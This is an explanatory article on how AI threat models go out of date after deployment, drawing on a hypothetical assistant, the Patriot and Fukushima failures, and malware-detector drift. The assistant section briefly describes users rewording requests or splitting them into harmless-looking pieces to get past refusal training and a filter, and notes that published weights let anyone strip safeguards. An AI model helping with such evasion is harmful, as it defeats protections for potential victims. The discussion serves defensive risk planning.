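# Planning for AI systems whose threats change after deployment

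## What a threat model is and how it goes out of date

A threat model is a description of who or what could cause harm, how, with what resources, and which assumptions the defence relies on. Security engineers write threat models before they build a defence. Developers of AI systems now write them too, usually before releasing a system, and use them to choose protective measures. The system may then stay in use for months or years. During that time, the people who might misuse it learn, its surroundings change, the developer adds features, and sometimes a danger appears that nobody had written down.

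The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's glossary entry for *threat modeling* defines it broadly, as a form of risk assessment that covers both the attack on a system and its defence. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), which deals with inputs built to make a machine-learning system err (adversarial examples), uses a stricter definition. A threat model there specifies the conditions under which a defence should be secure and exactly what it guarantees, and it normally includes assumptions about the adversary's goals, knowledge and capabilities. The paper argues for this on scientific as much as security grounds, because a bare claim that a defence works is either impossible or trivially easy to refute, depending on how strong an attacker the reader has in mind. *Demystifying Information Flow Downgrading using the Real--Ideal Paradigm*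 (2026), a paper in computer-security theory, points out that every system is safe from an adversary who does nothing and observes nothing, while no system is safe from an omnipotent one. Someone has to decide which adversaries between these extremes a system should withstand, and the threat model records that decision.

A system's design basis is the set of threats and conditions that its builders design it to withstand. Nuclear engineers use the term formally, and the International Atomic Energy Agency's glossary defines it as the conditions and events that designers explicitly take into account so that a facility can withstand them and stay within authorized limits. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has a companion term for deliberate attacks. Its glossary entry *Design-basis threat (DBT)* describes the term as covering the type, composition and capabilities of the adversary that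 a security system should stop. NRC's *Threat Assessment* explains that the Commission's staff follow intelligence on potential adversaries to decide how much protection is enough. Most of that analysis is not public. The NRC has kept design basis threats in its regulations since 1979 and revises them when the threat environment changes.

A threat model can include threats that the design basis leaves out. For example, a developer may write down that a foreign intelligence service could misuse its product and still decide not to build defenses against that threat.

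A safeguard is any measure meant to prevent or limit harm from an AI system. NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft guideline, lists many, such as training a model to refuse harmful requests, running classifiers that detect and block misuse, and limiting who may use the riskiest features. It also warns that safeguards are often brittle, and that a model trained to refuse a request will often comply if someone rewords it. This is one reason why *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) recommends independent layers of safeguards, so that others can still prevent harm when one fails. Deployment means making a system available for use, and how a developer does this matters as much as when. The developer can open the system to a small group first, sell access through an online service, or publish the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained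 model) for anyone to download.

### One assistant and its threat model

One example is a general-purpose AI assistant that answers questions and writes short programs. The developer runs it on its own servers, and people use it through a chat window. Before release, the developer forecast one kind of misuse in particular: somebody with little skill would ask for ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The developer therefore trained the assistant to refuse such requests, filtered each message and reply for code that locks files, and arranged to close accounts that repeatedly set off the filter.

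| Part | What the developer wrote before release | What would make it false | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actor | One person with a basic technical background who wants money | A man asks for software that will let him read his former partner's messages | A threat was missing from the start |
| Means | The person asks for ransomware in plain words and copies out the code | Users learn to split the request into harmless-looking pieces | Adversaries adapt |
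| Resources | An ordinary account, a few hundred dollars and some weeks of spare time | The developer lets the assistant run and correct its own code, and the weeks shrink to an afternoon | The system gains abilities |
| Target | Office computers in small firms, most with up-to-date software | The maker of a popular accounting program stops issuing security fixes | The environment drifts |
| Taken for granted | The assistant only produces text, and a person must do everything else | The developer connects the assistant to email and the web | The system gains abilities |

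The actor in this table resembles the ones that real developers describe. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) collects every description of a threat actor in the published safety policies of twelve AI developers, for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Amazon's policy describes a "moderately skilled actor" with an undergraduate's understanding of offensive cyber operations. Magic, a smaller company, was more specific, describing a talented computer-science undergraduate with three months and a million dollars of computing. Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia described no actor for either danger. Zhang objects that a label such as "well-resourced" gives the people who test a model nothing to test against. More importantly here, a vague threat model never visibly goes out of date, because nobody can point to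 the part that has become false.

The last row is the easiest for developers to leave out. NIST's draft breaks a threat profile into the malicious task, the actor, how the model is used and the mechanism of harm. It covers existing barriers to harm separately, under risk assessment. But *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), which reports on a workshop, describes risk models as resting on many assumptions about how often attackers try a given scenario, how much expertise each step requires, how well countermeasures work, and how far an AI model's abilities translate into practical help for an attacker. Any of these assumptions can become false without the rest of the document looking wrong.

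### Four kinds of change

Drift is a change in a system's operating conditions that is not a response to its defences. The company that makes the accounting program may never have heard of the assistant, but its decision makes small firms easier to attack, and clumsy code that used to fail now works.

An adaptive adversary observes a defence and changes its behaviour to defeat it. The users who split up their requests, for example, do so because the filter stopped them when they asked outright.

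The system itself can also gain abilities or uses, as the assistant does when the developer connects it to email. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) notes that makers of aircraft software freeze it after certification, whereas AI systems keep changing through retraining, fine-tuning (further training on new data) and wider access to tools. A new use can change the threats even if the model stays the same. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) gives the example of a logistics AI in a defence ministry, which faces different threats from the same model in a hospital supply chain.

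Finally, a threat model may omit a threat that already exists at release, and the developer may learn of it only later. The man who wants his former partner's messages could have made his request on release day, and the filter would have let it through because monitoring software doesn't lock files.

These distinctions matter because the failures leave traces in different places and need different remedies. Drift like that in the accounting-software example may leave no trace in the assistant's own records, because the same people ask for the same things and the filter blocks the same share, even though each request that gets through does more damage. The developer has to look for evidence in outside sources, such as security bulletins or reports from victims, and the best remedy may be to get the firms to replace the program. NIST's draft accordingly tells developers to revise their risk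 estimates when the broader ecosystem becomes more or less vulnerable.

Adaptation shows in the records, but it can be misread. When users learn to split their requests, the filter blocks fewer of them, and a manager who counts blocked requests will conclude that misuse is falling. A run of near-identical requests from one account, each slightly reworded, is a better sign of adaptation. After each repair, the same users can study the change, so the developer should plan for more repairs.

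How much a record can be trusted depends on the threat. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems* (2026), a reference design for systems of AI agents, rates the log of an agent's reasoning as strong evidence against error and unintentional drift, but rates it zero against an adversary who controls the component that writes it.

New abilities are the easiest changes to put a date on, since the developer usually added them. The natural response is to run a check before the feature goes live. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of AI systems that predict their surroundings, includes such a check in its safety architecture, where the assumptions behind earlier safeguards are reviewed before an update goes through. But the check can miss abilities that nobody knew about, since these will not appear in the list of changes. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*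 points out that developers discover what a model can do after training rather than define it beforehand.

Developers usually learn about a threat they missed from the start when someone outside complains about a harm that no internal measure counts. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems* uses a table of nine threats to set the minimum scope of a quarterly red-team exercise, in which testers play the attacker, and to determine which risks management formally accepts. If a threat is missing from the table, nobody has to test for it and nobody has knowingly accepted it. When a missing threat comes to light, the developer should add it to the threat model and also ask what else the same people, with the same habits of thought, would have overlooked.

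Developers can mistake a change in ordinary use for an attack. *Securing AI Agents in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) lists signs that a defence needs updating and sensibly grades the responses, from adjusting a detection threshold, through adding layers of defence, to a redesign when basic assumptions about the threat model have changed substantially. But the survey too quickly treats a fall in detection accuracy as a sign of adversarial adaptation. Suppose a new school term brings the assistant thousands of students with homework about computer viruses. The filter's accuracy falls even though no adversary has done anything. A developer who assumes an attack and tightens the filter will lock out the students without stopping any attacker.

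### Three questions about a failure

Suppose that a year after release, a dental practice loses its patient files to ransomware that somebody wrote with the assistant's help. Three questions about the developer can have different answers: was its forecast wrong, was its design too narrow, and was its plan too slow to change? People who first react by saying that the developer failed to see the attack coming may be right, but they are treating the three questions as one.

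Checking whether the forecast was wrong means comparing what the developer wrote before release with what happened. If the attacker was a lone novice after money, as the developer predicted, then something else went wrong. NIST's draft calls for a similar comparison, between past risk predictions and the actual effects of similar models already in use. A single case rarely shows whether a forecast was wrong. If the developer put the chance of such an attack at one in ten, the attack does not refute that estimate. Under deep uncertainty, where the parties do not know or cannot agree on the probabilities, there may be no forecast precise enough to score.

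Whether the design was too narrow depends on the design basis. The developer may have predicted in writing that users would split their requests, and still have chosen a filter that scans one message at a time because scanning whole conversations cost too much. In that case the forecast was right, but the design did not cover it. Carlini and colleagues give researchers a strict rule for such cases. If researchers claim that a defence resists changes to an image up to 1.5 on one measure of size, an attack that stays small on a different measure is worth publishing, but it does not break the defence, because they never claimed it would resist that attack. This rule works well for judging research claims, because it stops critics from testing a defence against one claim and faulting it for another, but it does not help the dentist. Once a product is on the market, replying that an attack fell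 outside the design basis only raises the question of who chose the design basis and why they stopped where they did.

A design can also protect against more than the forecast predicts. NIST's draft suggests a margin of safety, a buffer between the risk that a developer estimates before release and the risk it expects in the real world, partly to allow for what attackers will learn after deployment. If the margin is large enough, a wrong forecast does no harm. A robust plan extends this idea by performing acceptably over a wide range of plausible futures.

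A plan can also fail because it is updated too slowly. Suppose the forecast and the design were both reasonable at release in March, but users learned to split their requests in May, and the developer noticed in August and installed a new filter in November. The plan was out of date for six months even though nobody had misjudged the threat at release. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* warns against revising risk models on a fixed schedule alone, which is too slow when conditions change quickly and wastes effort when they barely change. The workshop proposes recording each assumption with its evidence and a level of confidence, so that when a threat report or a batch of usage logs arrives, the people in charge can tell which assumptions it puts in doubt.

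A plan for responding to new threats, however fast, works only if the developer can still change something. The assistant's developer runs the model on its own servers and can replace the filter for every user at once. If it had published the weights instead, anyone with a copy could remove the safeguards, and the developer could not recall the copy or monitor its use. Zhang argues that developers who publish weights therefore have the most urgent need for a precise description of the adversary, and that they should write it before they run their evaluations, while they can still decide whether to release the model.

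## Engineered systems that met threats outside their design

An event exceeds a system's design basis when it is larger, longer or of a different kind than anything the builders planned for. The system may still survive, because builders usually leave some margin and some parts turn out stronger than required. At the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan, the earthquake of 11 March 2011 shook the buildings harder at some frequencies than the design assumed. The running reactors still shut down automatically, and the emergency diesel generators started when the outside power lines failed, according to the *Fukushima Nuclear Accident Analysis Report* (2012) by TEPCO, the plant's operator. Less than an hour later, a tsunami that also exceeded the design knocked out all but one of those generators.

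### A missile battery that ran too long

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US Army barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 Americans. The Los Angeles Times reported in *Computer Blamed for Patriot Failure* that another 97 people were wounded and that the Patriot air-defence missiles guarding the area never fired. The US General Accounting Office (GAO), in *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), traced the failure to a small error in how the system's computer handled time.

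Engineers designed the Patriot for a war in Europe, against Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles flying at up to about 1,500 miles an hour. They expected crews to move often to avoid detection and to operate for only a few hours in one place. In Saudi Arabia, the Army generally put the batteries in permanent positions and used them against Scuds, which fly at about 3,750 miles an hour.

After the Patriot's radar detects a possible missile, the computer uses the target's speed and the time to predict where the object will be next, and examines only that patch of sky, called the range gate. The system's clock counted tenths of a second as whole numbers, which the computer converted into seconds using registers only 24 bits long. One tenth can't be written exactly in binary with a finite number of digits, just as one third can't in decimal, so the conversion lost about 0.000000095 seconds with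 every tick. After 100 hours, or 3,600,000 ticks, the computed time was 359,999.6567 seconds instead of 360,000, an error of 0.3433 seconds.

| Hours running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) | Shift as a share of the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 | 2.5% |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 | 20% |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 | 50% |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 | 120% |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 | 250% |

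The first three columns come from GAO, and the last extrapolates linearly from an Israeli measurement of a 20 percent shift after eight hours. Patriot officials told GAO that the system cannot track a Scud once the shift reaches 50 percent, which at this rate happens after about 20 hours. The distances imply a target moving at about 2,000 metres a second, somewhat faster than the speed GAO gives for a Scud. At GAO's speed, the shift after 100 hours would be about 575 metres, still roughly twice the width of the gate. The fault hardly mattered under the original assumptions, because after four hours the gate would be about nine metres off for an aircraft flying at 1,500 miles an hour.

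The Army had two weeks' warning from data recorded on Israeli Patriots. American commanders had declined to use data recorders because they feared the recorders might shut the system down. Officials at the Army's Patriot Project Office received the Israeli data on 11 February, confirmed the loss of accuracy, and released corrected software on 16 February. But they thought the Israeli experience was unusual, assumed that other crews did not run their systems for eight hours or more, and never used the data to calculate when a Patriot would stop working. On 21 February they warned users about "very long run times" without saying how long that was. The battery at Dhahran had been running for over 100 hours when the Scud arrived. The new software reached Dhahran the next day, after delays in arranging wartime transport.

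Crews could have removed the error without new software. Restarting the computer took 60 to 90 seconds and reset the clock to zero, so a message telling them to restart every few hours would have been enough. The Army modified the Patriot's software six times during the conflict to suit its new surroundings, but officials kept the old assumption about running time even after they had data that contradicted it.

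### A gun that Soviet helicopters could outrange

The US Army's Sergeant York was a pair of radar-directed cannons on a tank chassis. The Army wanted it to counter missile-carrying helicopters that hugged the ground and fast, low-flying jets, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Gun designed to protect ground troops*. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger cancelled the gun in August 1985, before it saw combat. By then the Army had spent $1.8 billion, and the manufacturer, Ford Aerospace, had delivered 65 of up to 618 guns, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Pentagon Drops Gun After Seven Years and $1.8 Billion* (1985). Weinberger said tests had shown that the gun could not effectively meet the growing Soviet threat, and suggested that its cannons lacked the range to hit helicopters with modern missiles.

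The dates fit poorly with the account that the adversary improved while the Army was building the Sergeant York. *An Ineffective System*, a page on Russell Phillips's own website and not a strong source, reports that the Soviets had introduced a helicopter missile with a range of five kilometres by 1977, when the Army's older Vulcan gun could reach only 1,200 metres. Ford received its contract in 1981. The Federation of American Scientists' *M247 Sergeant York DIVAD* even lists that missile among the reasons the Army needed a new weapon. If so, the Army probably knew about the missile before it chose a cannon, and the specification was too narrow from the start. Ford said the gun had met the Army's contractual specification, which may well be true even if the specification did not fit the threat.

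The Sergeant York's radar may have been a worse problem than its range. According to Time, the radar could not locate even hovering helicopters, in which case a longer-ranged cannon would not have helped. In *The Army Should Confirm Sergeant York Defense Gun's Reliability and Maintainability* (1983), GAO had urged the Army to demonstrate that the gun was reliable before ordering more. Two years later the Pentagon's chief weapons tester wrote that the limits on a set of live-fire trials were "significant", the Los Angeles Times reported in *Pentagon Office Questions Value of DIVAD Gun Tests* (1985). After the cancellation, GAO recommended in *Sergeant York* (1986) that the Army test whether future weapons are suitable and effective before approving the first production run.

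The Sergeant York is therefore better evidence about committing to production before testing than about a changing adversary. By FAS's count, it was also one of four successive air-defence programmes that the Army cancelled over three decades, at a total cost of more than $6.7 billion. It is hard to blame all four cancellations on one bad forecast.

### The wave at Fukushima Daiichi

TEPCO originally designed Fukushima Daiichi for a tsunami of 3.1 metres, the highest level the 1960 tsunami from Chile reached at a nearby port. (Heights at the plant are measured from a reference level 0.7 metres below mean sea level in Tokyo Bay.) The company later produced several higher figures.

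| Year | Basis of the estimate | Height at Fukushima Daiichi | What TEPCO did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1966 | The 1960 tsunami from Chile | 3.1 m | Designed the plant for it |
| 1994 | Review of past tsunamis | 3.5 m | Nothing further |
| 2002 | Japan Society of Civil Engineers' method | 5.4–5.7 m | Raised pumps by 20 cm and sealed openings |
| 2008 | Trial: large earthquake directly offshore | 8.4–10.2 m at the water intake, 15.7 m on land | Asked the Society to study the question |
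| 2008 | Trial: repeat of a tsunami of the year 869 | About 7.8–8.9 m | Surveyed the coast for old deposits and asked the Society to study the question |
| 2009 | The Society's method, with newer sea-floor data | 5.4–6.1 m | Improved the pump motor seals |
| 2011 | The actual tsunami | About 13 m at the shore, 11.5–15.5 m around Units 1 to 4 | |

The highest estimate was based on a 2002 statement by a government research body that an earthquake of about magnitude 8.2 could occur anywhere along the ocean trench, including off Fukushima, where no large one had been recorded. In 2008 TEPCO's engineers took the computer model of an earlier earthquake farther north and moved it to the part of the trench opposite the plant. They presented the results in June and July to Sakae Muto, the deputy head of the nuclear division, and Masao Yoshida, a general manager. An offshore breakwater would cost tens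 of billions of yen and take about four years to build. The two men decided to ask the Society to study the matter and to keep using its existing method in the meantime. TEPCO explained both trial calculations to the regulator on 7 March 2011, four days before the tsunami.

TEPCO defends the decision by saying that nobody had an agreed model of an earthquake source off Fukushima, and that its staff considered the trial figures unrealistic. It adds that no official body had predicted the magnitude 9.0 earthquake that occurred, in which several regions of the sea floor moved together. The point about the earthquake is fair, and the trial's 15.7 metres came close to the real flood partly by luck, since the trial used a smaller earthquake and put the wave at the shore too low. But other earthquakes could also have endangered the plant, since both trials of 2008 gave waves higher than its pumps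 could withstand.

The National Diet of Japan's inquiry was much harsher. *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission* (2012) called the accident "manmade". The commission found that TEPCO and its regulators had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all electricity. It also found that TEPCO had privately postponed its deadline for a required safety review, which would have covered tsunamis, from June 2009 to January 2016. In the commission's view, sound management acts on a risk whose probability is undeniable, even before science has settled the details.

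The commission has the better argument about the duty to act, but a breakwater approved in July 2008 would have taken four years to build and been finished only in 2012. Only measures that were quicker to install, such as watertight doors or portable power supplies, could have helped in March 2011. The commission also disputed TEPCO's claim that the tsunami alone caused the accident, because the earthquake might have damaged Unit 1 and nobody could yet inspect the equipment inside.

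### Sudden failure and gradual loss

The Patriot became less accurate from its first hour of operation, but at Fukushima Daiichi the sea could rise several metres without affecting the reactors. Above about six metres it threatened the seawater pumps that carried heat away, and above ten metres, the ground level of Units 1 to 4, it reached the buildings that held the generators and power panels. Nuclear engineers call it a cliff-edge effect when a slightly worse event has far worse consequences. Four reactors lost power at once because one flood reached equipment that was supposed to provide independent protection.

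When performance degrades gradually, measuring the right quantity gives warning of failure. Eight hours of Israeli recordings were enough to predict failure at 20 hours, because the error grew in a straight line. When a system fails suddenly past a threshold, measurements made well below that threshold are much less informative. Decades of small waves at Fukushima showed only that small waves did no harm, and the engineers had to calculate the effect of a larger wave to find the threshold.

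The Patriot's clock error grew smoothly, but the system could no longer track a Scud once the gate had moved halfway off the target. An operator who watched only for missed missiles would have seen nothing until then. The AI assistant described earlier could fail in the same way. Suppose its developer tests it in conversations of 20 messages and then lets it work unattended for days. If its refusals weaken slowly as the record of its work grows, tests at several lengths would show the decline, but a count of successful attacks might stay at zero until the first serious one.

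A design limit is more dangerous when the threat is a human adversary. A helicopter pilot who knows a gun's range can choose to fire from just beyond it, whereas the height of a sea wall has no effect on the height of the waves. A defence that stops every attack within its limit may therefore stop very few of the attacks that people make.

### The design basis threat after September 2001

Nuclear regulators have to set such limits for human attackers, and call them the design basis threat. The attacks of 11 September 2001 made the existing American version look too weak. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) first raised it on 29 April 2003, through orders to operating plants. Congress then used the Energy Policy Act of 2005 to tell the Commission which further matters to consider (Congressional Research Service, *Nuclear Power Plant Security and Vulnerabilities*). The NRC's *Design Basis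 Threat* (2007), a general rule published that March, required plants to plan for several coordinated groups of attackers, suicide attacks and attacks on their computers. The Commission wrote other security orders from the same period into regulation only in 2009, with *Power Reactor Security Requirements* (2009).

The orders took 19 months, and the general rule took five and a half years. A regulator that can issue binding orders before finishing a rule can respond to a new threat sooner, but with less public debate.

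Even the revised threat was smaller than the attack that prompted it. The Commission declined to make plants defend against the deliberate crash of a large airliner or against a group of 19 attackers, the number thought to have taken part in September 2001, as World Nuclear News reported in *NRC updates terrorism regulations*. It left out aircraft because other federal organisations, including the military, deal with threats from the air. That division is defensible, because a private guard force cannot shoot down an airliner, but it makes a plant's safety depend on those organisations.

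Subsection B.5.b of a US security order from this period covered measures to keep nuclear fuel cool after an explosion or fire had wrecked a large part of a plant. Japan's regulator did not pass these measures on to TEPCO. The National Diet of Japan's commission concluded that the Fukushima accident might have been preventable if the regulator had done so and TEPCO had adopted them. The measures were intended for terrorist attacks, but a plant that has lost power needs cooling whatever the cause.

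### Survivors, and what failures cannot show

Dhahran and Fukushima Daiichi are well documented because they ended badly. GAO investigated after 28 soldiers had died, and nobody would have commissioned a similar report on a Patriot that ran for 30 hours and faced no missile. Such cases can show how a system fails outside its design basis, but not how often, because there is no count of the systems that went beyond their design basis without failing.

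The same selection affects warnings. After the accident, everybody could see that the 15.7-metre estimate deserved attention. In 2008 it was one of several estimates, and calculations based on two prefectures' tsunami models had recently put the wave at about five metres. To judge how good a warning was, an inquiry would also need to know how many equally alarming estimates were not followed by a disaster.

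A fairer comparison includes every nuclear plant in TEPCO's table of tsunami estimates, regardless of what happened to each one. The plants used different reference levels, so the heights can be compared only within a row.

| Plant | Estimate in force before 2011 | Tsunami of 2011 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fukushima Daiichi | 6.1 m | 13.1 m | Core damage in three of six reactors |
| Fukushima Daini | 5.2 m | 9.1 m | All four reactors safely shut down |
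| Onagawa | 13.6 m | 13.8 m | No core damage |
| Tokai No. 2 | 5.7 m | 5.4 m | No core damage |

The wave was higher than estimated at three of the four plants, and one of those three lost reactors. A single event on one coast is far too little data to calculate a failure rate, but it is enough to compare the plants.

A revised tsunami estimate helped protect Tokai No. 2. The plant's 2002 estimate was 4.9 metres, lower than the wave that later hit it. In 2007 its operator recalculated with a wave model from the local prefecture, got 5.7 metres and raised the walls around the pump room. Onagawa's operator estimated two to three metres when it applied to build in 1970, then raised the estimate to 9.1 metres by 1987 and 13.6 by 2002. The 2002 figure was still 20 centimetres too low, but a modest safety margin can cover an error of that size.

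Fukushima Daini, about 12 kilometres from Daiichi and run by the same company, is the clearest case of a plant that survived a threat well outside its design. The tsunami flooded its whole waterfront. Luckily, the wave was about four metres lower than at Daiichi, and the plant never lost outside power. Its main buildings stood on ground 12 metres high, so most had little water around them. Staff then supplied temporary power to the emergency seawater system and brought all four reactors to cold shutdown.

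Two reactors at Daiichi itself also survived. Units 5 and 6 stood three metres higher than the others, and the water around them was at most about 1.5 metres deep. One emergency generator at Unit 6 kept running and supplied both units with electricity. The National Diet of Japan's commission noted that this generator was air-cooled, so it didn't need the seawater pumps, which the wave had disabled. This gave workers time, which they used to restore cooling. The commission added that both units could easily have been lost too.

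## Drift in the environment

A program that screens phone apps or chat messages can get worse even if nobody attacks it, because the material it screens changes a little every month. This gradual change differs from what happened at Fukushima Daiichi, where one extreme wave struck after decades of small ones.

Probability gives an exact way to describe this. Let x be an input, such as an app, and let y be its correct label, such as "malicious" or "harmless". The joint distribution P(x, y) is the frequency of each combination of input and label, and it splits into two factors:

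P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y|x)

Drift changes P(x, y), the joint probability of an input x and a label y, after the developer has built the detector. It can change how often an input turns up (P(x)), the probability that this input has a particular label (P(y|x)), or both.

### Inputs, mix and meaning

In covariate shift, only P(x), the distribution of inputs, changes. For example, a new version of Android gives programmers new functions, and soon many apps use them, both harmless and malicious. The correct label for any particular app stays the same, but the detector may mislabel these apps because its training data contained few like them.

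The share of apps that are malicious can also change, even if malicious and harmless apps each look the same as before. Suppose a detector catches 80 percent of malicious apps and wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless ones. If 100 of every 1,000 apps are malicious, it flags 80 of those and 9 harmless apps, so about 90 percent of its alarms are correct. If only 10 in 1,000 are malicious, it flags 8 of those and about 10 harmless apps, so more than half of its alarms are false even though its error rates haven't changed. Nobody knows the true share for Android. *TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) collected estimates ranging from 6 to 18.8 percent and settled on 10. *Beyond the TESSERACT* (2025) warns that this figure may no longer hold.

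In the worst case P(y|x) changes, so the same input should get a different label. Suppose a user asks the AI assistant described earlier for a script that checks an accounting program for newly published bugs. While the program's maker fixes each bug within days, the script mostly helps offices check their own software. After the maker stops issuing fixes, a thief can use the same script to find offices he can break into. *Drift-Aware Explainable Prioritization for Windows PE Malware Forensic Triage* (2026) uses "concept drift" only for changes in the relation between inputs and labels. Many security researchers use the term for any mismatch between training data and later data, so a paper that reports concept drift may not have shown that the correct label changed for any input.

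These changes can overlap. In the example with 1,000 apps, the fall in the share of malware also halved the probability that a flagged app was malicious, which is a change in P(y|x). Distinguishing the changes still helps a developer choose a remedy. If the mix has changed and the developer knows the new mix, moving the detector's threshold is often enough. If the inputs are unfamiliar, the detector needs new examples. If the meaning of inputs has changed, some of the old labels are now wrong, and adding more old data makes the detector worse.

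### How shuffled test data hid the problem

For years, researchers reported nearly perfect scores for Android malware detectors. Pendlebury and colleagues traced much of this success to how researchers tested them. The usual method, ten-fold cross-validation, randomly divides the apps into ten parts and tests the detector on each part after training it on the other nine. A detector can therefore be trained on apps from 2016 and tested on apps from 2014. Malware also comes in families of closely related programs, so the training set will probably contain a relative of almost every malicious app in the test. A deployed detector has to deal with families that did not exist when its developer trained it.

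In *TESSERACT*, an extended study under the same title, Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024) measured the difference on 259,230 Android apps from 2014 to 2018. They counted an app as harmless if no antivirus product flagged it and as malicious if at least four did, and left out those in between. About 10 percent of the apps were malicious. They tested two detectors that use the same features of an app, such as the permissions it requests and the functions it calls. Drebin draws a linear boundary between the two classes, and DeepDrebin is a neural network.

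An F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged apps that are malicious) and recall (the share of malicious apps that are flagged), so it is low if either is low. On shuffled data, Drebin had an F1 score of 0.85 and DeepDrebin 0.84. When the researchers trained the detectors on data from 2014 and tested them on data from 2015 to 2018, Drebin scored 0.47 and DeepDrebin 0.36. Kan and colleagues describe the loss as up to 50 percent. By these scores, it is 45 percent for Drebin and 57 percent for DeepDrebin.

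TESSERACT sets three conditions for a fair test of a malware detector. Every training app must be older than every test app, the harmless and malicious apps must come from the same period, and the test must contain a realistic share of malware. Breaking the last condition can double a score without any change to the detector. A version of Drebin trained mostly on malware scored 0.39 when 10 percent of the test apps were malicious and 0.80 when 90 percent were.

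Mismatched periods have a less predictable effect. If all the malware is older than the harmless apps, a detector may learn to recognise old software instead of malicious software. This mismatch raised Drebin's score from 0.58 to 0.77 in the 2018 study but lowered it from 0.47 to 0.30 in the extended study. A flawed test may therefore make a detector look worse than it is, and correcting for the flaw afterwards is hard.

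Test design may also explain why researchers disagree about which methods work best. Le (2026), in *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments*, compares careful studies of network attack detectors and finds that a different algorithm performed best in each. The studies' designs differ in so many ways that Le attributes the conflicting rankings to the tests rather than the algorithms.

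### A score for performance over time

A single F1 score for four years hides when the detector got worse. Pendlebury and colleagues therefore introduced the area under time (AUT), which Kan and colleagues also use. The researcher computes a score F for each of N periods, averages each neighbouring pair, and then averages the results:

AUT = (1/(N − 1)) × the sum, for k from 1 to N − 1, of (F(k) + F(k+1))/2

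Suppose a detector has F1 scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5 in four successive periods. The averages of neighbouring periods are 0.85, 0.70 and 0.55, and their mean is the AUT, 0.70.

The same scores in reverse order also give 0.70, so AUT alone doesn't show whether a detector is failing or improving. It is also a poor measure of the detector's current performance, which is 0.5 in this example. Over the full 48 months, Drebin's AUT was 0.50 and DeepDrebin's was 0.49. In three-month windows, Drebin began at 0.75, fell to 0.31 early in the third year, recovered to 0.55 late in the fourth, and ended at 0.14. Unlike the Patriot's clock error, these scores did not change in a straight line, so the early ones were little help in predicting the later ones.

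A researcher can also get a good result by chance because of the dates picked for training and testing. *Beyond the TESSERACT* recommends repeating the test with a window that moves through the data, so that the result doesn't depend on one split.

In *Robust Machine Learning for Malware Detection over Time*, Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues (2022) looked for the cause of the decline using the earlier set of 129,728 apps. Drebin flags an app if its score is zero or higher. The average score for harmless apps stayed about the same, while the average for malicious apps had fallen below zero after ten months. To find the features responsible, the researchers multiplied each feature's weight by the rate at which the feature was becoming more or less common in malware. Roughly 100 of more than 465,000 features caused most of the decline. Some were signs of malware that had gone out of use. Others,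 mostly common web addresses, had been signs of a harmless app but were now appearing in malware.

Android seems to be an especially unstable environment. Kan and colleagues also tested a detector for Windows programs, which had an AUT of 0.80 over 21 months, and one for PDF files, which had 0.97 over ten weeks, though that is too short a period to say much about drift. The Windows result may overstate drift, because the people who compiled the data deliberately chose more elusive malware for the second year.

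### The same test on a million apps

The TESSERACT data end in 2018. In *LAMDA*, Haque, Hossain and colleagues (2025) assembled 1,008,381 Android apps from 2013 to 2025, excluding 2015, for which their source had no usable records. They trained four kinds of detector on apps from 2013 and 2014, holding back the last month of each year to test them under familiar conditions. The table shows the results for LightGBM, which combines many decision trees.

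| Test period | F1 | Malicious apps missed | Harmless apps wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last months of 2013 and 2014 | 0.975 | 1.7% | 2.7% |
| 2016–2017 | 0.595 | 50.5% | 1.9% |
| 2018–2025 | 0.472 | 64.1% | 1.3% |

The other three detectors did not do meaningfully better, with F1 scores between 0.42 and 0.48 in the last period. The false-alarm column is the most worrying for operators, because false alarms fell as the detector got worse. Complaints from the makers of harmless apps would have fallen too, and a manager who relied on those complaints would have thought the detector was improving.

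The figures for 2016 and 2017 are the most reliable because each year has more than 20,000 malicious apps. Detection dropped suddenly between those two years, which the average doesn't show. The spread that Haque and colleagues report around the average implies that LightGBM missed about one malicious app in five in 2016 and about four in five in 2017.

The average for 2018 to 2025 is less reliable. It gives every year the same weight, although the researchers found 46,355 malicious apps for 2020 and only 23 for 2025. With 44,640 harmless apps in 2025, a false-alarm rate of 1.3 percent would produce about 580 false alarms, so even a detector that caught all 23 malicious apps would have an F1 of about 0.07. Part of the low score therefore comes from the changed mix of apps. The share of malware missed does not depend on the mix, but for 2025 it is calculated from only 23 apps.

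The amount of drift also depends on who collected the data. On API Graph, an older collection of Android apps, LightGBM's score fell from 0.86 to 0.67 after a year and then stayed at about 0.68. LAMDA confirms that old detectors fail on new malware, but its numbers are a poor basis for predicting how fast any particular detector will fail.

### Sepsis alerts in the first weeks of COVID-19

Drift can also happen within weeks. Many American hospitals use software that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and alerts staff when the risk is high. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* compared alerts in the three weeks before and after each health system's first COVID-19 case in 2020. The hospitals had 35 percent fewer patients after the first case, but alerts rose by 43 percent, from 953 to 1,363 a day. The share of patients who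 set off an alert rose from 9 to 21 percent.

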